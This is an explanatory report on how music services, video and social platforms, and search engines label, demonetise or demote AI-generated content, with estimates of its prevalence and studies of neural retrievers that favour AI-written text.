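If a detector caught 95% of AI-generated tracks and people played the missed ones 20 times as often as the caught ones, actual listening to AI-generated tracks would be about twice the published figure. If it caught 99.8%, as Deezer claims its detector does, actual listening would be only 4% higher. People could plausibly play missed tracks much more often, because those tracks can still appear in recommendations and uploaders with popular songs have more reason to remove the traces of AI.

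The AI-generated act Sienna Rose released ten albums between September and December 2025 and had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart before people questioned whether the artist was real, according to Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*. A few AI artists can therefore draw large audiences even when the average share of listening is tiny, but one successful act cannot show how a typical AI-generated song would do with normal recommendations.

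Even a small share of the streams on a large service is a lot of listening. Apple's two billion manipulated streams were less than 0.5% of its total, so the total was more than 400 billion. If AI-generated music made up 0.25% of that total, it would have been played more than a billion times in a year.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A streaming service could measure the effect of demotion with a randomised experiment. It would randomly divide newly detected AI-generated tracks into two groups, exclude one from recommendations as usual, and treat the other like any new music. After three months, it would compare the two groups' average plays per track, leaving out fraudulent streams.

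It should also count the plays of new human-made tracks by artists with equally few followers. Suppose these averaged 12 plays, while AI-generated tracks averaged 10 with normal recommendations and 4 when excluded from them. Demotion would then have cut listening by 60%, and listeners' own preferences would explain little of the gap between the human-made tracks and the excluded ones. If the AI-generated tracks averaged 5 and 4 plays instead, demotion would have made only a small difference, because they would have been unpopular even with normal recommendations.

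The service should assign each artist's whole account to a group, rather than assigning tracks individually. A listener who finds one song through a recommendation may then play the artist's other songs, and if those were in the excluded group, the extra plays would reduce the measured difference between the groups. A third group with labels but normal recommendations would separate the effect of the label from that of exclusion.

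The experiment would need to expose few listeners to AI-generated music. If 4% of excluded tracks had at least one play in three months, as at Tidal, about 9,000 tracks in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 5% with 90% probability. Deezer could fill the normally recommended group in ten days by assigning it 1% of the AI-generated tracks it receives. Assigning whole accounts would require more tracks, because songs from the same account tend to do well or badly together. Measuring the average number of plays would require even more, because one hit can outweigh thousands of unplayed songs.

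Existing policies also allow some weaker comparisons. Deezer could compare tracks that scored just above its classifier's threshold with tracks that scored just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that Deezer recommends only the lower-scoring tracks. But there may be few tracks that close to the threshold, and those may be unusual, such as songs with both human and AI-generated parts.

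Spotify could compare plays of AI personas before and after it excluded them in 2026. Artists just below its audience threshold could serve as the control group, since staff had not yet reviewed them. But the badge and the exclusion are part of the same policy, so either could have caused a fall in plays.

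## Video sites and social feeds: what they label, demote and miss

The largest video sites and social networks mostly label AI-generated content and leave it in their recommendations. When they demote or demonetise it, they usually do so because it is mass-produced, deceptive or low-quality, so a well-made synthetic video can spread and earn money like any other. Many AI-generated posts never get a label. In the largest test described here, journalists posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only a third of them.

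### YouTube's disclosure rule

Since 2024 YouTube has required creators to say when they use AI to make realistic video, and it labels the videos they declare. According to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, most labels at first appeared only in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. Videos on sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections and finance also had a label on the video itself.

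The current rule, set out in YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, covers four uses of AI:

- making a real person appear to say or do something they did not
- altering footage of a real event or place
- generating a realistic scene that never happened
- making music that is the main focus of the video

Creators don't have to disclose AI-written scripts, beauty filters, clones of their own voice or anything clearly unrealistic. Apart from the music rule, disclosure depends on whether the result could mislead viewers, not on how much of it AI made. A fully AI-generated cartoon needs no disclosure, but a travel film shot by a human crew does if it includes one generated clip of a surfer at a real beach.

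In May 2026 YouTube made its AI label for realistic content more visible by moving it directly below the player for long videos and onto the picture itself for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* also announced automatic detection. If a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect significant realistic AI content, YouTube adds the label itself.

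Creators on YouTube can usually remove an automatic label by changing their disclosure answer to "No", unless they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, the file contains C2PA metadata or YouTube applied the label after a manual review. Automatic detection therefore works better on people who forget to disclose than on people who want to deceive. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose can lose videos or income, but YouTube first has to find out that their answers were false. The C2PA exception also gives dishonest uploaders a reason to strip the metadata, because a label based only on a classifier is easier to remove.

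Letting creators correct wrong labels makes sense at YouTube's scale. Users upload more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter. If 18 million of them contained no realistic AI content, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 18,000 wrong labels a day. YouTube gave no error rates in its announcement, but it said that a label alone doesn't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, so a wrong label should harm a creator less than a wrong demotion would.

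### Rules against mass-produced video

YouTube shares advertising and subscription revenue with creators through its Partner Program. In July 2025 it renamed the programme's "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covered mass-produced videos, which it said had never been allowed to earn money. The marketing news site PPC Land quoted YouTube's assurance that using AI tools to improve storytelling would not affect payment, although the new name could suggest a rule against synthetic media.

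YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named fighting "AI slop" as a priority for the year in a public letter in January 2026. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* reported that he promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on YouTube's systems against spam and clickbait. He did not promise to reduce AI-generated video in general. Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported that YouTube would support good AI content, and the same letter described new AI products for creators.

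Several of the most popular AI slop channels disappeared that month. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, had published a list of such channels in November 2025, and now found that 16 of the 100 with the most subscribers were gone or empty. According to Net Influencer, 11 no longer existed and five had no videos left. Together the 16 had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

Tubefilter gave the number of missing channels as at least 18, compared with Kapwing's 16. The difference may come from double counting. Roth, in *YouTube’s top AI slop channels are disappearing*, named two missing channels and then mentioned 16 others, but Kapwing's 16 appear to include those two.

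Neither number shows how many channels YouTube terminated. A YouTube spokesperson told Roth that the company had removed 11 for breaking its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, and had suspended one from the Partner Program. The owners had renamed, hidden or deleted the rest. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* nevertheless reported that YouTube had terminated 16 channels under its "inauthentic content" policy. That policy covers payment, whereas YouTube said it removed the channels for spam, and its *Spam Policy* applies to all content, including videos made without AI.

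### What YouTube will not pay for

In July 2026 YouTube replaced its guidance on inauthentic content with three categories of video that can cost a channel its income. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* called this a new policy, but a YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules had not changed.

**Generic or repetitive content** looks as if it came from a template. Examples include slideshows with little commentary and stories that repeat the same characters and outcome across videos. The examples include AI-generated videos only if they use generic templates and add nothing of the creator's own.

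**Unsatisfying or off-putting content** relies on shock or emotional manipulation, as in a series about animals in danger. It also includes realistic images that trick viewers into believing a celebrity has died or a disaster has happened. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that channels built on distressing material could lose their income whether or not they used AI, The Desk reported.

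**AI personas related to sensitive topics** are synthetic people who pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. One of YouTube's examples is an AI "doctor" who recommends remedies.

The first two categories concern repetition, manipulation and deception, and a channel could break either rule without using AI. The third depends on AI, since a person with no medical training who gave the same advice on camera would not fall into it. In an interview covered by Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, Halprin described YouTube as "agnostic" about creators' tools, but the third category is an exception.

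Engadget also wrote that YouTube would remove all three types of content, but the rules apply only to creators who want to earn money from their videos. A channel that loses its income can stay online, and the payment rules don't stop YouTube from recommending its videos.

YouTube's reviewers judge a channel as a whole because they can't check every video. They may look at its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, the videos that account for most of its watch time, and its titles and thumbnails. This works well for repetitive channels, because compression doesn't hide that a channel has uploaded the same story 200 times. It doesn't help reviewers identify a single synthetic video on an otherwise ordinary channel.

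Demonetisation by YouTube could discourage people who publish AI-generated videos for advertising revenue, but it would do little to stop propagandists. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that covered Russia's war in Ukraine with synthetic presenters, fabricated headlines and scripts written by language models. In January 2026 one of its channels, Expert News, falsely claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

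Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported in June that YouTube was also testing viewer surveys to flag low-quality AI videos, or "AI slop". Viewers can say whether they disliked a video, but they are less reliable at judging whether AI made it. Some creators who never show their faces say YouTube's crackdown on AI slop already penalises them.

YouTube has separate quality rules for children's videos. It can cut the income of channels that focus on low-quality material for children, including confusing videos, which it says are often mass-produced or automatically generated. After roughly 200 organisations wrote to the company about AI slop, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids, but gave no date. Many of the app's viewers are too young to read a label, so their parents would have to act on it.

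### How much AI slop Kapwing found

The most widely quoted figures on AI slop come from Kapwing's study of October 2025. In the first part of the study, staff looked through the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country and picked out the AI slop channels by hand. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) reports that 278 of the 15,000 channels (1.9%) contained only AI slop, and that these had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers.

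Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* counted 20 such channels among the top 100 in Pakistan, 14 in Egypt, 11 in South Korea and nine in the United States. The most viewed was Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, with 2.07 billion views.

In the second part, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It classed 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", which it defines as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video, often made with AI. None of the first 16 videos fell into either category.

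Down reported the 104 videos as AI slop, but Kapwing's results call them AI-generated. Slop is a narrower category, which Kapwing defines as careless, low-quality content that someone has generated automatically and distributed "to farm views and subscriptions or sway political opinion". To apply this definition, a researcher has to judge how a video was made, how good it is and what its uploader wanted. Viewers often misjudge how a video was made, and a 30-second clip rarely reveals the uploader's motive. Kapwing doesn't report having a second person check its classifications or comparing them with a detector's.

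The 21% also comes from a single feed. A recommender adapts to what an account watches, so one early choice can affect hundreds of later videos. The usual margin of error for 500 independent random draws, about four percentage points either way, therefore doesn't apply. Kapwing's description doesn't say how long its staff watched each clip or in which country they opened the account. The result suggests that a new user can see a lot of AI-generated video without seeking it out, but it is weak evidence about people with years of viewing history.

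The 1.9% and 21% figures can both be correct, because the first is a share of popular channels and the second is a share of videos in one feed. A few channels can produce many of the Shorts that a recommender picks. Kapwing's report also cites a Guardian analysis, which found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content. New types of channel usually make up a larger share of the fastest-growing channels than of the most popular ones.

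Kapwing's income figures are much less certain than its view counts. According to Down, the 278 channels earned about $117 million a year. Kapwing took the midpoints of estimates by Social Blade, a statistics site that multiplies views by an average rate. Its estimate for Bandar Apna Dost is $4.25 million a year, or about $2 for every 1,000 of the channel's total views. This estimate doesn't use payment records, so it would be the same if YouTube had demonetised the channel. The estimates also leave out income from other sources. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel with 2.02 billion views, had a profile link that appeared to earn commission from an online shop, which losing YouTube's payments would not affect.

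Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells video-making tools and a striking figure about slop brings it publicity. Its counts may still be accurate, but nobody else appears to have repeated them with the same method.

If all 16 channels missing after the January removals were among the study's 278, they accounted for about 16% of that group's subscribers and 7% of its views. Soon after the removals, Tubefilter's ranking of the 50 most-watched channels still included several that published AI slop.

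### What other platforms do

YouTube's approach is typical of large platforms. Gao and colleagues found that 25 of the 27 platforms with explicit rules on AI-generated content in mid-2025 applied their existing rules to it, such as those on fraud, impersonation and abuse. One of the researchers works at Google, which owns YouTube, but the study relies on published rules that anyone can check.

Platforms that require disclosure do so for different reasons. Six large ones, including TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, are mainly concerned with realistic content that could mislead viewers. Three sites for writers and artists, DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, want to separate machine-made work from human work, so they require disclosure when AI played a large part. An AI-generated painting of a dragon would need a label on Pixiv but not on YouTube. The number of labels on a video site therefore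 doesn't measure how much of its content is AI-generated, even if every uploader follows the rules.

Only five platforms described penalties for repeatedly failing to disclose AI content. Platforms also have an interest in keeping AI content acceptable, since 17 of the 40 surveyed offered their own AI tools.

**TikTok** requires labels on realistic AI-generated content and adds a label itself when it detects AI. In 2025 users couldn't remove these automatic labels. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos through its detection systems. Early in 2026 the figure was at least 1.3 billion, according to Particle.news' *YouTube Purges Major ‘AI Slop’ Channels, Erasing About 4.7 Billion Views*. Neither figure is given with the total number of AI-generated videos on TikTok, so the rise could reflect better detection or more AI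 video. In late 2025 TikTok promised tools that would let users choose how much AI-generated content they saw, according to a news article reproduced in the forum thread *The Concept of Post Fact Society*.

**Meta** looks for metadata from other companies' generators and uses classifiers on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2025 it did not require users to label AI-generated images, but labelled those it detected. Its label originally read "Made by AI", but The Verge reports that Meta changed it to "AI Info" after photographers complained about labels on photographs they had only edited in Photoshop. The new label doesn't falsely describe edited photographs as made by AI, but viewers can no longer tell from it whether an image is AI-generated or AI-assisted. Meta is stricter with advertisements. Since 1 June 2026 it has scanned every advertisement on Facebook and Instagram for AI-generated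 images and video, and advertisers can't opt out of the labels, according to Compare the Cloud.

**Pinterest** labels the AI images it detects and lets users see fewer of them in categories they choose. A reporter who tried the controls on Pinterest and DeviantArt found them hard to locate and still saw many posts that looked AI-generated, according to AI Directory. Pinterest's setting can't filter out AI images that the platform fails to detect.

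**LinkedIn** uses metadata to label images and video. On 30 July 2026 it added a button for reporting AI slop and introduced classifiers that reduce how often such posts are recommended, according to Compare the Cloud. These measures again target slop, so useful posts written with AI can still be recommended.

**Snapchat** has gone further than the others by restricting content based on its origin. On 2 August 2026, it stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of public videos. The rule is close to Deezer's for music and gives uploaders the same incentive to hide their use of AI or add a little human footage.

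**Substack**, which hosts newsletters, did much less in 2025. Gao and colleagues found that it had no published rules on disclosing or labelling AI-generated content and no special limits on posting it. Labelling text would also have to rely on classifiers more than labelling any other medium, because copying words into a new document leaves any metadata behind.

Most of these platforms offer no switch that hides AI-generated content. AI Directory reports that The Verge asked Meta, Google and TikTok whether they planned one, and none announced one. In November 2026, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) recommended only workarounds, such as spending less time on Shorts or paying for YouTube Premium to avoid AI-generated advertisements.

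### Tests of whether labels appear

Journalists have tested the labels by making images and videos with well-known generators, posting them without disclosure and checking what viewers would see. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one video. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger test in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026.

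| Test | Material | Platforms | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video from OpenAI's Sora | Eight, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube | By one platform, YouTube |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%); best platform Pinterest, 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

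One video is too few to estimate how often a platform applies labels, but it can show what happens to a file's provenance record, since a platform probably handles most uploads of the same kind the same way. The Post had confirmed that its video carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI and generative AI. All eight platforms removed them, so viewers could no longer inspect the record.

Every platform except Instagram did better in Indicator's second test than in its first. In the October test, TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, so its later score of about a third was an improvement. The March results predate YouTube's automatic detection and the EU's marking duty, so labelling may have improved again since.

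These tests were easier than real conditions in one respect. The journalists used generators from companies that had promised to mark their output, so platforms had to do little more than read the marks. Platforms will label less of the content that comes from unmarked generators or has had its marks removed. The tests also used only AI-generated content, so they measure recall but not false positives.

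A rough calculation shows how these limits combine. Let m be the share of AI-generated uploads from generators that mark their output, a the share of those that a platform labels, and c the share of the remaining uploads that it catches in other ways. Then

share labelled = m × a + (1 − m) × c

Suppose 30% of AI-generated uploads come from such generators and the platform labels half of them, as YouTube did in March. If a classifier also catches 14% of the other 70%, as the best detector did on re-posted video at a 1% false positive rate, the platform labels about 25% of all AI-generated uploads. Labelling every upload from such generators would raise this only to about 40%. Honest disclosure would add to both figures.

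### Where the labels get lost

A label based on a mark appears only if the generator adds the mark, the file keeps it, and the platform reads it and shows viewers the result. The tests found failures at every stage.

Some AI generators left out Content Credentials, which record a file's provenance. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard, but Indicator reported that in March 2026 it did not seem to be attaching them to images and videos from meta.ai. The Washington Post found that OpenAI attached them to videos from the Sora app, but that the version for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark.

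Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that cropping an AI-generated video, or saving it on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, could remove the metadata marking it as AI-generated. The device used for the upload also affected the results in March. People routinely do these things with no intention to deceive, so a missing label is poor evidence of dishonesty.

Platforms also failed to recognise some marks that were present. Besides C2PA, companies use a simpler metadata tag from IPTC, which published its own account of the March test. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed the IPTC tag on images from Meta AI, while Pinterest read C2PA records from OpenAI but not from Google. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, so they failed only on files from Google or Meta. If each company's tools had supplied a third of the files, a platform that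 missed every file from one company and labelled all the others would have scored 67%, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did. These faults should be much easier to fix than a weak classifier, because the evidence is already in the file.

The last failure is in what platforms show viewers. Adobe's Andy Parsons, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance data but sometimes use it only internally. When The Washington Post uploaded its video, YouTube put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where most viewers would not look, and nothing there mentioned AI. YouTube has since moved its labels for realistic content into view. California's 2027 display rule will not help with files that arrive without provenance data.

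## Search engines: ranking by quality, filtering by origin

A search engine has less evidence about a web page than a video site has about an upload. It doesn't host the pages it ranks, so it can't ask an uploader about AI use, and the text on a page rarely carries a provenance record. Google says it tries to rank useful pages first, whether people or AI wrote them, and that it penalises sites that publish worthless pages in bulk. Two smaller engines, Kagi and DuckDuckGo, demote or hide some results because AI made them.

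### Google's penalty for scaled content abuse

In its guidance on AI-generated content, Google (2023) said that it had responded to poor human writing by improving its systems for rewarding quality, rather than by banning human writing, and that it planned to treat AI-generated text the same way. It prohibited automation only where the main purpose was to manipulate search rankings.

In March 2024, Google (2024) replaced a spam rule about automatically generated pages with a broader one against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether software, people or both produce the pages. Google's examples include using generative AI to produce many pages that add no value, and republishing other sites' text after automatic translation or synonym replacement. The rule therefore covers a company that pays people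 to write 10,000 useless pages, but not a single poor AI-generated page or a large AI-generated site that helps its readers.

Google uses automated systems to look for violations. Its staff also review some sites and can impose a penalty called a manual action. Either way, a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. If the owner opens new sites to continue the same practice, Google may remove more of the owner's pages or bar them from features such as Top Stories.

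Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, so a poor AI-generated article on a respected site can start with an advantage. A separate policy covers third-party content that a site publishes mainly to exploit its good ranking. Google can penalise such pages in most of the world, but in the European Economic Area it now only ranks them separately from the host site.

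On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to the AI-generated answers in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The rules did not change, but the clarification means Google can penalise a site for trying to manipulate those answers, even if its pages never rank well in the ordinary results.

Google doesn't state on its policy page how many sites it penalises for scaled content abuse or how often it does so by mistake. Outsiders therefore can't work out the precision of these penalties.

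### What Google tells its quality raters

Google pays about 16,000 people to evaluate search results, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a blog post on search optimisation. In a typical test, these raters compare results from the current version of Search with results from a proposed one. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* explains that the ratings don't directly change any page's position. They can affect AI-generated pages indirectly, because Google uses them to evaluate changes to its ranking systems.

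In April 2025 John Mueller of Google's search relations team said that raters should look for pages whose main content came from generative AI and could give them the lowest rating, according to PPC Land's *Google updates Quality Rater Guidelines with AI content evaluation criteria* (2025). The section of the guidelines that Google recommends to website owners concerns main content with little effort, originality or added value, which suggests that the rating depends on quality rather than on AI origin alone. Under the guidelines, paraphrasing can still be valuable, for example when an expert explains a government policy in plain language.

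Raters don't have to establish whether AI wrote a page. According to the guidelines quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, they should give the lowest rating if they strongly suspect scaled content abuse after looking at several pages of a site, even if they are unsure how the owner made them. This is sensible because people are poor at recognising AI-generated text but can see when 20 pages repeat the same empty advice. TheGuideX reported in April 2026 that the September 2025 version of the guidelines was still in force.

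### Engines that filter by origin

Kagi is a search engine that charges its users instead of showing advertisements. Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) describes a system in which users report results they think are AI-generated, and Kagi checks each report against its own signals. According to Kagi's *SlopStop* help page, Kagi typically demotes a website if more than 80% of its pages are AI-generated. If a page is AI-generated but most of the site is not, Kagi labels the page and leaves its rank unchanged.

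Kagi is stricter with images and videos. It demotes each one that it confirms is AI-generated, and users can choose to hide these completely. Kagi usually reviews a report within a week, and any user can ask it to reconsider a flag.

Kagi defines slop as deceptive or low-value AI content made to manipulate rankings or attention, but its 80% rule measures only whether content is AI-generated. An accurate and useful reference site would break the rule if AI had written nearly every page. Because reviews start with users' reports, Kagi may overlook AI-generated sites that few of its users visit. It plans to use the reviewed sites to build its own classifier.

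DuckDuckGo's filter for AI-generated content covers only images. The company introduced it in July 2025, according to Engadget's *DuckDuckGo now allows you to filter out AI images in search results* (2025), and users have to turn it on. The filter relies on public blocklists of websites that volunteers compile by hand, so it can miss an AI-generated picture on an unlisted news site.

Filtering by origin can hide human work. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo becomes first browser to add AI image filter* reports that DuckDuckGo said it uses a volunteer-maintained "nuclear" blocklist. According to laylavish's *uBlockOrigin HUGE AI Blocklist*, this list includes sites with both human-made and AI-generated images, such as DeviantArt and ArtStation. If DuckDuckGo applies the whole list, an artist's own paintings on DeviantArt will not appear in filtered results.

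| Engine | Signal | Response | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Automated spam detection and staff review | Lower rank or removal for scaled content abuse, whatever its origin | None |
| Kagi | User reports and Kagi's own checks | Lower rank for mostly AI-generated sites and for AI-generated images and videos | None |
| DuckDuckGo | Public blocklists of websites | Optional hiding of images | No figure; the company says the filter won't catch everything |

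### How much of the web is AI-generated

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate, that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share of fully AI-generated pages must be lower, because the 24% includes pages that people wrote and AI revised. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and uses results from two text detectors, corrected for false positives and missed AI text.

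This share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English. On .com sites it was 29.5%, compared with about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

Graphite, which sells search-optimisation services, found a different trend among newly published English-language articles. Their AI-generated share rose sharply at first but was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues' summary. The AI-generated share of all pages can still rise while the share of new articles is stable. If 20 of 100 existing pages and 15 of 30 new ones are AI-generated, the overall share rises from 20% to 27%.

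But this effect should weaken as the overall share approaches the share among new pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth had accelerated, including among English-only pages. Much of the recent growth may therefore have come from pages other than articles, such as those of small businesses. The two studies also used different detectors, which may explain part of the difference. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, since its clients want to know whether AI-generated pages can attract visitors from search engines. Visokay and colleagues are academics, though their main detector is an open model from Pangram, which sells AI detection.

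AI-generated text is less common on sites that other important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a measure of these links devised by Google's founders. The AI share was 11.6% in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and WordPress.org, and 27.5% in the bottom tier, which contains 90% of all sites. PageRank also represents the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. Based on the study's averages for each tier, that person would find AI-generated or AI-edited text on roughly 16–21% of pages, a smaller share than in a random sample of the archive.

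### Correcting an estimate for detection errors

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites instead of pages. Its method runs the open detector Binoculars on 15 pages from a site and uses the spread of scores to judge whether AI wrote most of the site's text. The researchers tested it on human-made sites archived in 2014 and on sites whose text they had generated with AI. The method wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-made sites and missed about 2% of the AI-generated ones. With only one page per site, it wrongly flagged 0.70% and missed 15.2%.

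The researchers then applied the method to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. It flagged 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. With a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.12%, the formula that corrected Tidal's delivery figures gives a true share of

(0.209 − 0.0012) / (0.98 − 0.0012) = 0.212

The correction raises the estimate from 20.9% to 21.2%. This figure is accurate only if the method makes errors as rarely on current websites as it did in the test. The next table shows how the result changes if the method makes more errors. The 2% and 70% are invented for illustration.

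| Assumption | False positive rate | Recall | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the test | 0.12% | 98% | 21.2% |
| More false positives on current human-made sites | 2% | 98% | 19.7% |
| More missed sites because of newer language models | 0.12% | 70% | 29.7% |

Missed sites are probably the larger problem. He and Govindan describe their 20.9% as a lower bound because inexpensive open detectors miss text from the newest language models. A commercial detector could do better but would have cost more than 300 times as much.

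### AI-generated sites in search results

He and Govindan also ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing between February and August 2025 and looked at the top 20 results for each. Their method flagged 13.6% of the sites it could classify, or 13.8% after the same correction. For about two-thirds of the searches, at least one of the 20 results led to a mostly AI-generated site. If such sites were spread evenly across the results, a share of only about 5% would be enough to produce that figure.

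The 13.6% figure is based on only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results, because most did not provide 15 suitable pages. It is lower than the 20.9% for Common Crawl, but not necessarily because Bing ranks AI-generated sites lower. The Common Crawl sites date from about a year later, when AI-generated sites were more common. How-to searches may also lead to different kinds of sites from those in the archive.

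The flagged sites were more likely than other sites to sell goods or services. They were less likely to encourage return visits, for example by offering subscriptions, and appeared to make their money from single visits. Such sites depend heavily on search engines for visitors, so a lower rank would hurt them more than a newspaper with regular readers.

### Ranking models that favour AI-generated text

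A search engine that ranks by usefulness should treat two equally useful pages alike, whoever wrote them, but several experiments suggest that some widely used ranking models do not. Older methods such as BM25 compare the words in a query with the words in a document. Neural retrievers turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank documents by how closely their embeddings match the query's, so they can match texts that express the same idea in different words.

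Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite every document in two collections of human-written texts, one of scientific abstracts and one from Wikipedia. They then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran the same searches on the combined collection. To check that the two versions were equally relevant, they showed people 50 pairs from each collection along with a query. The majority answer was "equal" for all the abstract pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs.

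The table shows how often a relevant document came first in searches of the scientific abstracts. The slower model monoT5 re-ranks the top 100 results from BM25.

| Method | Human version first | AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| BM25 followed by monoT5 | 19.7% | 39.7% |

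When the neural retriever ANCE ranked a relevant document first, that document was the AI version 62% of the time. The re-ranker reversed BM25's bias towards human text and chose the AI version about twice as often as the original. The neural retrievers also favoured rewrites by ChatGPT.

The effect is smaller further down the list. Dai and colleagues measured the gap between the two versions' scores as a percentage of their average. For ANCE, it fell from 47% for the first result to 14% for the top five together, which suggests that the human version often appeared just below the AI one.

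### Why these models favour AI-generated text

Dai and colleagues proposed that AI text is easier for neural retrievers to process because it is more focused and predictable. Most retrievers are built on language models, and AI-generated text has lower perplexity than human text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation by having a language model rewrite documents with different amounts of randomness and comparing the rewrites' perplexity with the relevance scores ANCE gave them.

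In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original result but found that the bias depends on training. The retrievers in Dai and colleagues' experiment had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages that people had marked as relevant. Contriever favoured human-written abstracts by 20% for the first result before this training, but favoured the AI versions by 25% after it. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text in one collection and AI text in the other. Perplexity measured with the trained retrievers themselves predicted relevance little better than chance.

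A larger study confirmed the role of training. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, and the preference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 combinations of retriever and collection. General-purpose and unsupervised models gave mixed results. Lengthening the AI passages did not remove the bias, so it doesn't depend on their being shorter than the originals.

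Huang and colleagues traced the bias to the training examples. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly rarer words than the rest, and AI-generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward these features will therefore favour AI text even when it is no more relevant. But perplexity alone explains at most about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores, with a correlation no larger than 0.033 in size.

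*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) found that three retrievers had learned to favour comprehensive summaries of mainstream topics and were worse at finding niche or highly technical documents, even relevant ones. The study did not compare human and AI text, but language models readily produce such summaries, so this bias may also help AI-generated pages.

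Keyword search can also favour AI-generated text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword search favours human-written documents when people write the queries, but AI-generated documents when a language model has rephrased the queries. An AI assistant that rewrites its user's question before searching could therefore find more AI-generated pages than a search with the original question would.

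### What this means for demotion

If an engine's retriever favours AI text, a small penalty for AI-generated pages may only restore equal treatment. The timing of the penalty also matters, because search engines, like recommenders, usually pick a limited set of candidates before ranking them. Suppose an engine retrieves 100 pages and the bias pushes ten useful human-written pages down to positions 101–110. A penalty applied during ranking can move AI-generated pages to the bottom of the 100, but it can't add the ten pages that were left out.

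The engine could instead correct the retriever. Huang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 1,100 human passages with those of their AI versions and found that the two differed in a consistent direction. If n is a vector of length one in that direction and v is a document's embedding, the corrected embedding is

v′ = v − (v · n) n

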